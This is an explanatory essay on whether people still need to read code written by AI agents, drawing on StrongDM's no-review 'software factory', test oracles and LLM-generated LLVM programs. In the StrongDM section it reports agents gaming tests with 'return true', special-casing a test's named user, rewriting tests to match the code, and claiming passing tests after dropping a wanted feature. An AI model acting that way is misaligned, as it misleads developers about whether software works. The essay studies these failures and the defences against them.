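# Whether people still need to read source code written by AI agents

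## What source code is for and who reads it

Source code is the text of a computer program, written in a programming language that people can read. A processor cannot run it directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor executes. People can read machine code only with great effort.

For about seventy years, people wrote source code, and they or others later read it. AI models now write much of it. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. Some teams have stopped reading the code that models write. Programmers disagree sharply about whether that is safe and whether software will keep having source code at all.

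The models do this work as agents. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop. The model proposes an action, and a surrounding program carries it out with tools such as an editor or a compiler and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits the work or the run ends. The loop produces a lot of text. One developer in an earlier study that the paper cites saw a week's changes grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

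### One rule in three forms

Suppose a shop decides that "orders over 1,000 dollars get 5% off". That sentence is a specification, a statement of what a program must do. Specifications can be written in ordinary language, formal notation or a mixture. This one is easy to understand, but it leaves open what happens to an order of exactly 1,000 dollars, whether the 1,000 includes sales tax, whether the 5% comes off the whole order or only the part above 1,000, and how to round half a cent.

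*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) includes nearly the same rule in a longer specification for a small pricing program, and that specification settles all of this. The discount applies to the whole subtotal, before tax, and half cents are rounded to the nearest even cent. The discount starts when the subtotal is *at least* 100,000 cents. So an order of exactly 1,000 dollars gets 50 dollars off under Di Santi's rule and nothing under the shop's, though in conversation most people would take the two for the same rule.

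In the programming language C, the shop's version might look like this:

```c
int discount(int subtotal_cents) {
    if (subtotal_cents > 100000)
        return subtotal_cents * 5 / 100;
    return 0;
}
```

A reader who knows a little C can now answer the questions that the sentence left open. The `>` means that an order of exactly 1,000 dollars gets no discount. The division drops fractions, so an order of 1,000.30 dollars gets 50.01 off, where Di Santi's rounding would give 50.02. An experienced reader will also notice that an `int` usually holds numbers up to about 2.1 billion, and that multiplying by five exceeds that limit for any order above roughly 4.3 million dollars. Few people would think to test such an order. The code doesn't show whether the shop really meant "over", so someone has to ask the shop.

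On Intel-type processors, a plain translation of the `if` line begins with the bytes `81 FF A0 86 01 00 7E`. The first six compare the subtotal with 100,000, and the last skips the discount if the subtotal is less than or equal to that. In the *Instruction Set Reference* for these processors, 7E is the code for "jump if less or equal" and 7C for "jump if less". Changing 7E to 7C would give the discount to an order of exactly 1,000 dollars, so a single byte can change the rule from "over" to "at least". A specialist can work out from these bytes exactly what the processor will do. But the names are gone, and the bytes don't show that the number is money or that the jump is related to a discount.

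Legibility is the degree to which a competent person can work out from the code what it does and why. It declines in lower-level languages, but it depends on more than the language. The C function would run identically if its author had named everything `x` and `f`, but such names would make a program of a million lines close to unreadable. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) points out that programmers' conventions on naming, structure and layout developed around the limits of human readers, such as a working memory of about seven items, and argues that the conventions should change once the main reader is a machine.

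### Instructions, and a model of the problem

In *What Is Code?*, the programmer Unmesh Joshi (2026) gives a reason why those names matter even though the processor never sees them. Joshi argues that code has always been both a set of instructions to a machine and a conceptual model of the problem, made of the names, boundaries and relationships people use to reason about it. In the example, the comparison and the multiplication are instructions, while the idea of a subtotal, distinct from a total and counted in cents, belongs to the conceptual model. Joshi argues that language models are making the instructions easy to produce, and that the conceptual model is what remains valuable.

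Joshi goes further, arguing that people find the right concepts by writing and reshaping code, so passively reviewing generated code is no substitute. The danger is cognitive debt, the understanding a team fails to gain when it accepts code it has not worked through. An agent can add schedulers, transactions and other familiar-looking structures that compile and pass basic tests, while nobody on the team knows why they are there. The essay draws on experience and offers no measurements. Its distinction between instructions and concepts is still useful, because checking that the discount comes out right covers only the instructions, and a team could pass every such check without knowing how its own pricing works.

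### When people read code

People most often read source code during code review, when they examine a change to a program before a team accepts it. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a programmer or an agent submits the change as a "pull request", which others can comment on, accept ("merge") or refuse. Catching mistakes is only part of the purpose. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Addy Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. Much of the rest was teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. Review also assumed that colleagues could question the author later, but *Agentic process evidence* observes that there is no such author to question once an agent's session ends.

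People also read code on rarer occasions, when more may be at stake. When a program fails, someone reads the code to find the cause (debugging). Auditors from outside the team read it to check whether it complies with a rule. Courts and regulators read it to learn what the program did to customers and whether somebody intended it. Other people sometimes read it to learn a new algorithm, a method for solving a problem, that they want to use elsewhere.

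It is hard to establish how much agent-written code people review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI. However, a developer can read a change without leaving a record, and in the projects where the two could be compared, agent-written changes went without review somewhat less often than human-written ones (29% against 35%). Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. They warn that some comparisons reverse with the method. For example, whether agent-written changes get more or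 less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Both studies cover public projects, and review of companies' private code may look quite different.

### Tests and oracles

The usual alternative to reading a program is to run it. A test gives the program an input and checks the result. For example, it might check that an order of exactly 1,000 dollars gets no discount. Programmers call whatever determines whether the result is correct the oracle. It may be a list of answers worked out by hand, a second program known to be right, or a model that evaluates the output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "test oracle problem" as telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input, and they say a person has to decide when no automatic oracle exists.

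Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two kinds of oracle error, the miss and the false alarm. If the shop tests its discount only on orders of 500 and 2,000 dollars, a program with the wrong byte passes, which is a miss. If whoever wrote the expected answers took "over" to mean "at least", a correct program fails, which is a false alarm.

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice's software. Its operator, who had no training in programming, built it through agents and relied on tests, monitors and reviewing agents because she could not review the code herself. Several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total. Another monitor treated long-running work as a failure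 and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which disrupted the service. This is a single case, but it suggests that relying on checks also takes skill, because someone has to know what each check observed.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about reading code often slide between three different questions:

1. Must a person read every line?
2. Must some person be able to read any line?
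3. Must source code exist at all?

Osmani doesn't think people need to read every line, but still wants a person to own each decision to release. That position is compatible with insisting that people be able to read any line. An investigator may need only twenty lines out of a million, but nobody knows beforehand which lines those will be.

Compilers are the standard precedent for reading less code. After FORTRAN, an early programming language, brought automatic translation in the 1950s, checking every machine instruction became impractical, and Ferris and Bonilla trace how assurance moved to proofs of correctness, standard test suites and random comparisons between compilers. They call the analogy limited, since agents guess at what the user left unstated and may modify their own tests. It is also limited because programmers who stopped reading machine code could still read the source code,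 while those who stop reading source code are left with the specification, which can omit a lot, as the example above shows.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recalls that diagram-based tools in the 1990s and 2000s were supposed to eliminate source code but did not. Di Santi gives a partial counterexample, GeneXus, which generated Java or Cobol from business rules and data descriptions. Developers maintained the rules and descriptions and never read the generated code. But GeneXus works in a narrow field, its generator gives the same output every time, and the Java was available to anyone who wanted to read it. The example is therefore evidence against the need to read every line, but it doesn't settle whether source code must exist or whether people must be able to inspect it. In *Fragments* (2026), Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, raises the possibility of storing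 a program in a form that people cannot read and using tools to display readable views of it. There would be no source code in the ordinary sense, but people could still inspect any part of the program.

### The two views

Nir Shavit, a professor of computer science at MIT, puts the case against readable code most boldly, in *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). Models write tidy functions with sensible names because they learned from human code. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then trained against themselves and arrived at moves that grandmasters struggle to explain, and Shavit expects code to go the same way once models train to optimise. Programs will become "algorithmic objects", which people test much as they test physical objects and can look inside only at great expense. Trust already works like this between people: a manager hands over a task, relies on the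 programmer's skill and asks for a repair if the result breaks. An AI author can always come back to analyse or change its work, so effort spent on readability is wasted. If people look after the specification and an independent oracle, Di Santi adds, they can discard a program and generate another in whatever form runs best, as he did with two small programs that had no conventional source code. (He accepts that some fields will still need human-maintained code, or that the law will require it.)

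The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez takes the opposing view in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), arguing that a specification exact enough to generate a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. Her example is OpenAI's Symphony, a program for coordinating agents, whose published specification contains database layouts, formulas and pseudocode. The sentence describing the shop's discount likewise becomes a clumsy version of the C code once someone has settled the boundary, the tax and the rounding. The AI Alliance's *Can We Eliminate Source Code?* concedes that any replacement would have to expose enough for people to check requirements and fix faults, and might end up very close to source code again. Someone must also understand the systems in case the tools become unavailable, as computing teachers discussed in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*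 (2026). And when a program does harm, its behaviour may not reveal why, so people need a readable text that already exists when the harm occurs.

Both arguments are weaker than they sound. Shavit relies on calling the author back, but *Beyond Human-Readable* notes that an agent normally starts each session with no knowledge of the code, which makes it more like a very fast newcomer than the original author. Legible code may help the agent too, since Joshi reports that models work better in code with clear, consistent names. On the other side, Gonzalez puts the Symphony specification at a sixth of the length of OpenAI's own program, which is still much shorter. The program she had an agent generate from the specification did not work, but she was using the models available in March 2026.

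The nine cases below cover each occasion on which people read code. StrongDM, a software company, forbids people to review its code. Some experiments with programs generated without source code provide evidence on whether source code needs to exist, and others provide evidence on whether people can debug what someone else's agent wrote. At Anthropic, an AI laboratory, the company's own models write most of the code. Payment card companies and the authorities that certify voting machines have rules on code review and clarity, and Volkswagen sold cars whose software could detect an official test. The last two cases are a program with a machine-checked proof and a set of algorithms that AI discovered. In every case, somebody had either a strong reason to read the code or a worked-out substitute for reading it, so the cases help with the dispute but are a poor guide to how people treat ordinary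 software.

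## A company that forbids people to review its code

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's employees can reach its databases and servers. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed a team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In its first hour, the team wrote a charter whose most important line told them to keep their hands off the code. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that this led to two rules: people may not write code, and they may not review it. He also writes that a team's software factory has room for improvement if the team has spent less than $1,000 per engineer that day on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

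A software factory, in this sense, is a process in which agents write, test and release software without people writing or reviewing the code. McCarthy thinks it became possible in late 2024. Until then, a model that worked on a program for long enough accumulated errors until the program stopped working. With a revised version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024, long runs began to improve programs. Models have improved a great deal since, and few people now doubt that agents can write the code. It is less clear how three people could tell that code they had never read was correct.

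StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a neural network, the numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody judges a model by reading its weights, and the team likewise judged its programs only by what they did. This is close to how Shavit expects people to treat "algorithmic objects". But StrongDM's agents still wrote ordinary source code. Simon Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, lists about 32,000 lines of Rust, Go and TypeScript in CXDB, a store for agents' conversation histories that the team released. Any programmer who knows those languages can read that code, even though the team stopped reading its own.

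### How "return true" passes a test

The agents didn't get very far until the team added tests. Then they began to take shortcuts, and McCarthy gives the example of `return true`, which makes a function answer yes to everything. He doesn't describe the program, but it is easy to invent a case for a product like StrongDM's. Suppose a function decides whether an employee may open a database, and every test happens to involve an employee who may:

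```python
def may_open(employee, database):
    return True
```

The function passes all the tests and lets everybody in. This is test gaming, which means satisfying a test without doing what its author wanted to check. A test with an employee who isn't allowed to open the database would expose this version. But an agent that can see the new test can write a function that rejects only that employee, by name. It can also rewrite the test to agree with the code, as McCarthy points out. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, imagines an agent that has to add GitHub sign-in. The agent finds room for only three buttons, drops a sign-in method that customers wanted, and still reports that the tests pass.

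Anyone who read the two lines of code above would see the problem at once. Checking the code by reading it takes very little effort in a case like this, and StrongDM had to build something fairly elaborate to do without it. The same shortcut would be much harder to spot among 32,000 lines, especially if it looked like a reasonable special case.

### Scenarios kept away from the agents

The team responded by writing "scenarios", which are stories about what a user does from beginning to end. In an invented example, a new engineer asks in Slack for access to the customer database, her manager approves, and she gets access that ends after eight hours. Simulated users act the story out on the finished program, and a language model judges whether the result would satisfy the user. Willison traces the idea to a 2003 paper on scenario testing by Cem Kaner, whose two kinds of oracle error appeared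 in the previous section.

StrongDM often kept the scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents could not see them. An agent that has not seen the scenario about the engineer cannot copy the names from it into its code. Machine-learning researchers similarly keep a "holdout set" of data out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers. Willison compares StrongDM's approach to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

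The separation is incomplete, because the scenario results influence the code even if no agent ever reads the scenarios. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the process feeds a sample of the output back to the agents and repeats until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing. Researchers have the same problem with holdout sets. If they consult the same set a hundred times and keep whatever scores best, they end up fitting the model to it. They usually fix this with a second set that they use only once, at the end, but McCarthy doesn't describe one. His account also includes a picture of an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models drafted at least some of them. If so, the same misunderstanding about what users want could get into both the program and the scenarios.

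### Satisfaction as a fraction

Ordinary tests either pass or fail. Much of StrongDM's software contained language models, which can respond differently each time, so the team replaced pass or fail with a score called satisfaction. McCarthy defines it as the fraction of all observed runs, through all the scenarios, that "likely satisfy the user". Since a model does the judging, in practice this means:

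satisfaction = runs that the judging model accepts ÷ all runs

The following figures are invented. Suppose the simulated users complete 1,000 runs, of which 950 are truly good and 50 are bad. The judging model accepts 98% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Bad runs | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All runs | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

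The satisfaction score is 941 out of 1,000, or 94.1%. That is close to the true figure of 95%, but partly by luck, because the 19 good runs that the judge rejected (false alarms, in Kaner's terms) offset the ten bad runs that it accepted (misses). The team sees only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the other rows, a person would have to judge a sample of runs by hand and compare those verdicts with the model's.

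The judge's misses matter more as the process goes on, because if the agents repair the 40 bad runs it caught, the only bad runs left are ones it accepts. More runs won't help if the judge consistently misses the same problem, for instance because it never checks that access ended after eight hours. A single fraction also counts all failures equally, so a clumsy message lowers the score as much as letting a former employee open the payroll database. McCarthy reports neither a satisfaction score nor the judging models' error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far StrongDM's real figures were from these.

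### Copies of Okta and Slack

StrongDM's scenarios involved other companies' services, and running thousands of scenarios against the real services would have been slow and risky. The team therefore had agents build working copies of Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira (which tracks tasks), Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. It called the collection the Digital Twin Universe.

As Willison understood the method, the team gave its agents the public documentation for a service's API, the interface through which other programs use it. The agents wrote a self-contained program that imitated the interface, then added simplified screens on top. Taylor later explained that he kept the copies faithful by requiring them to be fully compatible with popular services' public client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to those services. StrongDM's *Digital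 Twin Universe* adds that the team also compared each copy with the live service until it found no more differences.

The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying fees or hitting usage limits. It could also test failures that would be dangerous on a live service, and replay any run under the same conditions. Willison shows a screen from the copy of Slack in which about nine simulated employees introduce themselves within 80 seconds, shortly before they need access to other simulated systems.

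The comparison with the live service is probably the best part of the design, because it checks the copy against the real Okta, which no agent at StrongDM wrote. But the comparison can miss differences, because client libraries use only the features their authors thought worth supporting, and a service can change afterward. Suppose the copy of Okta ends a suspended employee's sessions immediately, while the real one takes an hour. Every scenario about suspended employees would pass, but the real product would let them in for an hour. A person reading StrongDM's code would be unlikely to catch this either, since the mistake is about how somebody else's service behaves.

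Building such copies has since become more common. Willison (2026) reported that Amazon had released an official copy of many of its cloud services for testing, and that a large group of agents had written it in 29,684 commits (recorded changes) over the project's first three weeks.

### The top of Shapiro's scale

The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro noticed that companies adopting AI for programming passed through similar stages, which reminded him of the levels of driving automation that the US road safety agency set out in 2013. *The Five Levels* (Shapiro, 2026) starts with "spicy autocomplete", where a model suggests bits of code as someone types. At higher levels, people move from writing code to reviewing it, and then to writing specifications and checking results. At Level 5, the "dark factory", nobody looks at the code. Willison places StrongDM at this level. Stanford Law School's *Built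 by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that existing regulation is not prepared for the way StrongDM's rules change who is responsible for what software does. A team can reach Level 5 just by not looking at its code, whether or not the software is good, because Shapiro's scale measures only how much people have handed over to AI.

Willison visited with a small group of invited guests in October 2025, when the team was three months old. The service copies impressed him most. He also remarked on the choice of product, which managed users' permissions, because security software was the last thing he expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. He thought the most consequential question in software development was how to prove that a program works when agents write both the program and its tests, and he found the hidden scenarios a fascinating answer. He was less impressed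 by the price, since a thousand dollars a day comes to about 20,000 dollars a month for each engineer, and he managed well on a 200-dollar subscription. His visit is good evidence that the factory ran, but he saw demonstrations and couldn't judge from them how well the software worked for customers.

### Dark factories and lit ones

Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, takes the name "dark factory" from real factories where robots work with the lights off, such as those the Japanese company FANUC has run since 2001. He contrasts the dark software factory with a lit one, where agents still do most of the building, but people settle the product and its design before the agents start and read the output before release. Planning first saves effort later because a person can read a 200-line plan much faster than the 2,000 lines of code an agent would write from it.

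Even so, Osmani would let agents' code go unread where a check takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fake, such as a nightly job that fixes one kind of untidiness in the code. He would keep people involved where a mistake would do serious damage and only a person would catch it, as in sign-in systems and billing. StrongDM's software granted access to other companies' systems, so it looks like a clear case for human review. The team could reply that its scenarios and service copies had made the check easy and hard to fake. That is a fair reply if the judging model rarely misses a bad run, but McCarthy didn't publish the figures that would show whether it does.

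Osmani also worries about cognitive debt, which he calls comprehension debt. He cites Dex Horthy, co-founder of the tool maker HumanLayer, who ran a fully automated software factory for about four months during which nobody looked at the code. It ended in a serious failure, and finding the cause took painstaking manual debugging. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* quotes Horthy's explanation that training rewards a coding model when the tests pass, with "no penalty for eroding codebase maintainability". If he is right, StrongDM's scenarios would be slow to reveal the damage, because a tangled program can behave exactly like a tidy one until someone tries to change it.

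This is one person's experience, and HumanLayer has a commercial interest in the subject. Approving code doesn't prevent cognitive debt either. Osmani once accepted an agent's change that let users mark favourites, after the tests passed and it looked all right in his browser. When he went to adjust it a couple of days later, he could not explain how it worked. His approval would have satisfied a rule that a person must approve each change, but he still had to go through the feature step by step to learn it.

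### Was reading ever reliable?

On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable programs, announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their productivity, and that he relied on "extreme constraints" such as unit tests, quality metrics and mutation testing. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes his statement in full. The argument that followed soon became known as "no-look coding". *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes one camp that insisted on reading every line and another that considered reading code a bad habit. Kindel, who began programming in 1981, argued with both but thought Martin was right.

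Mutation testing can expose weak tests. A tool makes small deliberate errors in a program and reruns the tests to see whether any fail. In the shop's discount rule, it might change "over 1,000 dollars" to "at least 1,000 dollars". If the tests cover only orders of 500 and 2,000 dollars, they still pass, which shows that the boundary is untested. Mutation testing would help less with `return True`. The obvious change is to `return False`, which the tests would catch, so they would look adequate even though none of them involves an employee without access. The tool also can't determine which version of the discount the shop wanted.

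*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes Martin's posts from August, when he barely looked at the code but told people to read the agents' audits of their own work very carefully, especially the parts about gaps and work not done. He estimated a fivefold productivity gain after all the checks. He got good results from six agents working in sequence, but "very bad results" from six working in parallel, which duplicated each other's functions.

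By October Martin had "walked back on his harness use", according to Seemann, who mentions it only in passing as a sign of how quickly such advice goes out of date. The harness, the tools and checks that surround an agent, was only part of Martin's method. A programmer can give it up without going back to reading code, so his retreat doesn't settle the argument in favour of the people who read every line.

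Seemann, a programmer, had doubted that agents could usefully test one another's work. He first responded to Martin by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading had never been foolproof. Some research suggests that code review is among the better ways to find defects, but careful reviewers still miss some, and people who write tests forget cases. He compares the situation to self-driving cars, which need only be better than human drivers. He sees no inherent barrier to agents reaching that point with software, though he doesn't claim they have. When a serious defect does get through, he expects courts to look for a person to blame. Willison (2026) had come to a similar view of code review by August, writing that checking every line by eye had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

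They are right that reading misses things, but a team gains most from combining checks that miss different things. A scenario might catch a fault in how two services interact that no reviewer would notice, while a reviewer might notice the `return True` that no scenario touched. A team can safely drop either check only if its others find nearly everything that check found. The comparison with drivers also covers only defects, and most review comments are about other things. A team that stops reviewing needs another way to teach newcomers and share what it knows. StrongDM's three-person team could probably do that by talking.

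### What became of the factory

On 5 March, four weeks after McCarthy published his account, Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that the security company Delinea had completed its purchase of StrongDM. McCarthy's speaker profile on the conference site Sched now lists him as founder and chief executive of Diffusion, and describes his work as software factories for "high-consequence settings". Delinea and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, offer a product for other companies' software factories. It includes "human-gated deployment" and ties every critical automated action to a person who approved it. This is compatible with StrongDM's policy, because McCarthy's two rules only forbade people from writing and reviewing code, and approving a release is different from reading its code.

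There seems to be no public record of whether the factory still runs inside Delinea. StrongDM also appears never to have published how many defects or security incidents its unread code caused, or how much of the product that customers used came from the factory. StrongDM is the best-known company to have forbidden code review, and its method is described in detail, but there is almost no evidence of how well that method worked.

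A smaller company, Twill, has published better figures. It runs a hiring marketplace where members recommend people they know for jobs. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes how Cate helped move the marketplace off a system it had outgrown. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. Hotfixes, or urgent repairs to the live product, did not rise with them. There was one in July, eight in August, one in September, and four each in October and November. Seven of the August hotfixes were for defects, compared with two in October and one in November. Cate doesn't say that nobody reads the code, but two people can hardly read November's average of 31 changes a day carefully.

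Twill's safeguards differ from StrongDM's. An agent that fixes a bug must show that its test works by breaking the fix, naming the test that then fails, and restoring the fix. A second process repeats the check before merging. This makes it hard to merge a test that passes whatever the code does. Twill also runs around 900 test files against a real database and has dozens of other rules, each prompted by a bug or a near miss. It consistently spends more on running checks than on AI. People still approve database changes, compare how each release looks with the previous one, and sign in after a release to click through the product.

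The low number of hotfixes is encouraging, but it excludes defects that could wait for the next ordinary release, and it is weak evidence of how the code will hold up over several years. The August figure may be the most useful one for judging StrongDM. Twill launched its new platform that month, and Cate writes that this was when "theoretical validation met actual users" and exposed the team's blind spots. Twill's real users found failures that its checks had missed, and Twill added new checks after each failure. StrongDM's simulated users could find only the kinds of failure that a person or model had included in a scenario.

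## Generating programs straight from a specification

StrongDM's team stopped reading source code, but its agents still wrote it. In Di Santi's experiment, a model took a specification and wrote programs directly in a form that usually only compilers produce, without first writing Python, C or other ordinary source code.

### The specification and the check

Di Santi divides a specification into five parts and writes it as S = (R, C, I, T, O). His first task, a program that prices orders, has examples of each.

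| Part | Meaning | Example from the pricing task |
|---|---|---|
| R | Requirements | Reject an order from an unknown tax jurisdiction |
| C | Contracts, which must always hold | subtotal − discount + tax = total |
| I | Interfaces | An order comes in, and a result goes out, as JSON (a common text format for data) |
| T | Tests | Worked answers for representative orders |
| O | Operational objectives | Price 99% of orders in under a millisecond |

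A generator turns S into a program, A. Di Santi accepts the program if it passes a validation, V:

V(A, S) = V_RCI(A, S) ∧ V_T(A, T) ∧ V_O(A, O)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the program has to meet the requirements, contracts and interfaces, pass the tests, and achieve the operational objectives. V is an oracle. According to Di Santi, its approval shows that the program passed a particular, repeatable check, not that the program is correct.

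The pricing program adds up an order, takes off 5%, 10% or 15% depending on its size, and adds sales tax at the rate for one of five places. The second task, authorization, is closer to StrongDM's business. The program uses nine rules to decide whether one of four people may read, write or approve one of three resources, given the network they are using and the hour of the day. A rule that denies access overrides any rule that allows it, and the program denies access if no rule applies.

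### Twenty programs in LLVM

LLVM is a set of tools for building compilers. Many compilers translate source code into LLVM's intermediate form and then translate that into machine code. The shop's discount rule, 5% off orders over 1,000 dollars, might look like this in the intermediate form:

```llvm
define i32 @discount(i32 %subtotal) {
  %over = icmp sgt i32 %subtotal, 100000
  br i1 %over, label %yes, label %no
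yes:
  %times5 = mul i32 %subtotal, 5
  %off = sdiv i32 %times5, 100
  ret i32 %off
no:
  ret i32 0
}
```

The letters `sgt` stand for "signed greater than", and changing them to `sge` would give the discount to an order of exactly 1,000 dollars. This code is harder to read than C but much easier than the bytes that the processor runs, and it can keep names such as `subtotal`. So Di Santi removed the usual programming languages, but a specialist could still read what the model wrote.

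Di Santi generated ten programs for each task with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, using a setting that makes its output vary between runs. Each run started from the same frozen specification, without access to earlier programs. The prompt prohibited the model from using a high-level language as an intermediate step. He could control what the model saw, but he couldn't rule out that it worked out something like C before writing its answer.

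All 20 programs passed. Each pricing program had to pass 1,013 checks: nine fixed cases with known answers, four orders from unknown jurisdictions and 1,000 random orders. Each authorization program had to pass 1,020 checks: 12 fixed cases, eight invalid requests and 1,000 random requests. The authorization specification requires at least 14 fixed cases, and the results include no explanation for the difference. Di Santi defines "stability" as the share of generated programs that pass, so stability was 1.00 for both tasks.

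### Ten passes out of ten

Ten passes in ten attempts are weak evidence that the failure rate is low. If the model produces a failing program with probability p, the chance of ten straight passes is (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so with 95% confidence the data rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A generator that failed one time in five would still pass all ten attempts about 11% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 straight passes. Di Santi also notes, without giving figures, that ten runs bound the failure rate only loosely.

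This calculation covers how often the model writes a program that fails the tests. The evidence is stronger on how often a program that passed gives a wrong answer, since each program got 1,000 random cases right. If real orders resemble the random ones, the same arithmetic puts a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of orders that a given program prices wrongly. A shop with 10,000 daily orders could still have up to about 30 wrong prices a day.

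The 20,330 test runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Di Santi judged all ten programs for a task with the same oracle, so they probably faced the same 1,000 random cases. If so, an order missing from those cases was never tested on any of the ten programs.

### What a thousand random tests can catch

Random tests are good at finding mistakes that affect a reasonable share of cases. The pricing specification calls for banker's rounding, which rounds an exact half cent to the nearest even cent. A model might easily use ordinary rounding, which always rounds a half up. On an order of 100,010 cents, the 5% discount is 5,000.5 cents, which banker's rounding makes 5,000 and ordinary rounding makes 5,001. After the specification's 7.25% California tax, the customer pays $1,018.98 with banker's rounding and $1,018.97 with ordinary rounding.

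The two methods differ on one subtotal in every 40 in the 5% tier. If 200 of the random orders fell in that tier, about five would expose the mistake, and the chance of missing it would be around 0.6%. Catching the mistake requires comparing the program's output with the right answer. The contracts would not catch it, because whichever way the program rounds, the discount is still between zero and the subtotal, and the subtotal, discount, tax and total still add up.

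Random tests are much worse at finding rare mistakes. Suppose one of the programs charged nothing for any order containing a particular product code, and such orders came up once in a million. A thousand random tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing the mistake, and it would take about three million to have a 95% chance of catching it. Someone reading the program, even in LLVM, would have a good chance of noticing a comparison with a product code that isn't in the specification.

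Measuring which parts of a program its tests run can partly substitute for that reading. *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator*, by Taft, Richa and Toom, describes how developers of aircraft software do this, partly to make sure that no leftover code provides unwanted functions. A free-order rule would appear in such a report as a few lines that never ran, and a person or another program would then need to look at only those lines. Di Santi's validation didn't include this measurement.

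The authorization task has few enough valid requests to test them all, so it needed no random sampling. Four people, three resources, three actions, three networks and 24 hours make 2,592 combinations. The rules allow only 66 of them, so a program that denied every request would be right 97.5% of the time, though the fixed cases listed in the specification would expose it immediately. A smaller mistake could escape both the fixed cases and random sampling. For example, one rule lets Alice read the quarterly report over the office network from 8 a.m. If a program let her read it from 7 a.m., no fixed case would test that hour, and 1,000 random requests would include it at most about 32% of the time. Testing all 2,592 combinations would take seconds and would find every mistake of this kind.

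### Requirements that a test cannot see

Some of the specification restricts how the program works internally. One pricing objective forbids floating-point arithmetic (the approximate kind that computers use for fractions) anywhere in the handling of money. A program could break this rule and still pass every test, so someone or something has to examine the program itself, though a simple search for floating-point instructions would probably be enough.

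The results also have no column for the operational objectives, so the passes cover only part of the formula for V. Di Santi acknowledges that he hasn't yet measured speed, memory or energy use. This gap is significant because efficiency is his main reason for letting a program take a form that people find hard to read. A note he published in April described a small LLVM program that ran about 74 times as fast as a Python version. But Python is slow at such work, and an ordinary C program, which people can read, might have been about as fast as the LLVM one.

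The specification doesn't cover some other cases. It sets no upper limit on the size of an order, so two programs that passed every test could give different answers for an enormous one. It also doesn't say whether "us-ca" is an acceptable way to write "US-CA". Di Santi anticipated this kind of gap and told the model to list its assumptions before each program. People could usefully read those lists, which would be much shorter than the programs. But the assumptions could change each time the program is regenerated. If this month's program accepts "us-ca", customers' systems may come to rely on that, and next month's program could reject their orders while passing the same tests.

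### Stored data, connected programs and specification debt

Neither of Di Santi's programs keeps any data between requests, but most business software keeps records for years. Suppose a shop's first program stores what each customer owes in a column called `total`, and the regenerated one looks for `amount_due`. The new program might work perfectly on new orders but be unable to find any of the old ones. Di Santi calls this "regeneration amnesia". He proposes that the generator read the existing database and write the steps for converting it along with the new program. He considers checking those steps a major open problem.

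The programs were also isolated components, while real systems consist of many components that have to work together. The pricing specification, for example, expresses money in each currency's smallest unit, which is a hundredth of a dollar but a thousandth of a Bahraini dinar, and its output is a number with no currency attached. A separate billing program that assumed hundredths would charge a customer in Bahrain ten times too much, even if both programs passed their own tests.

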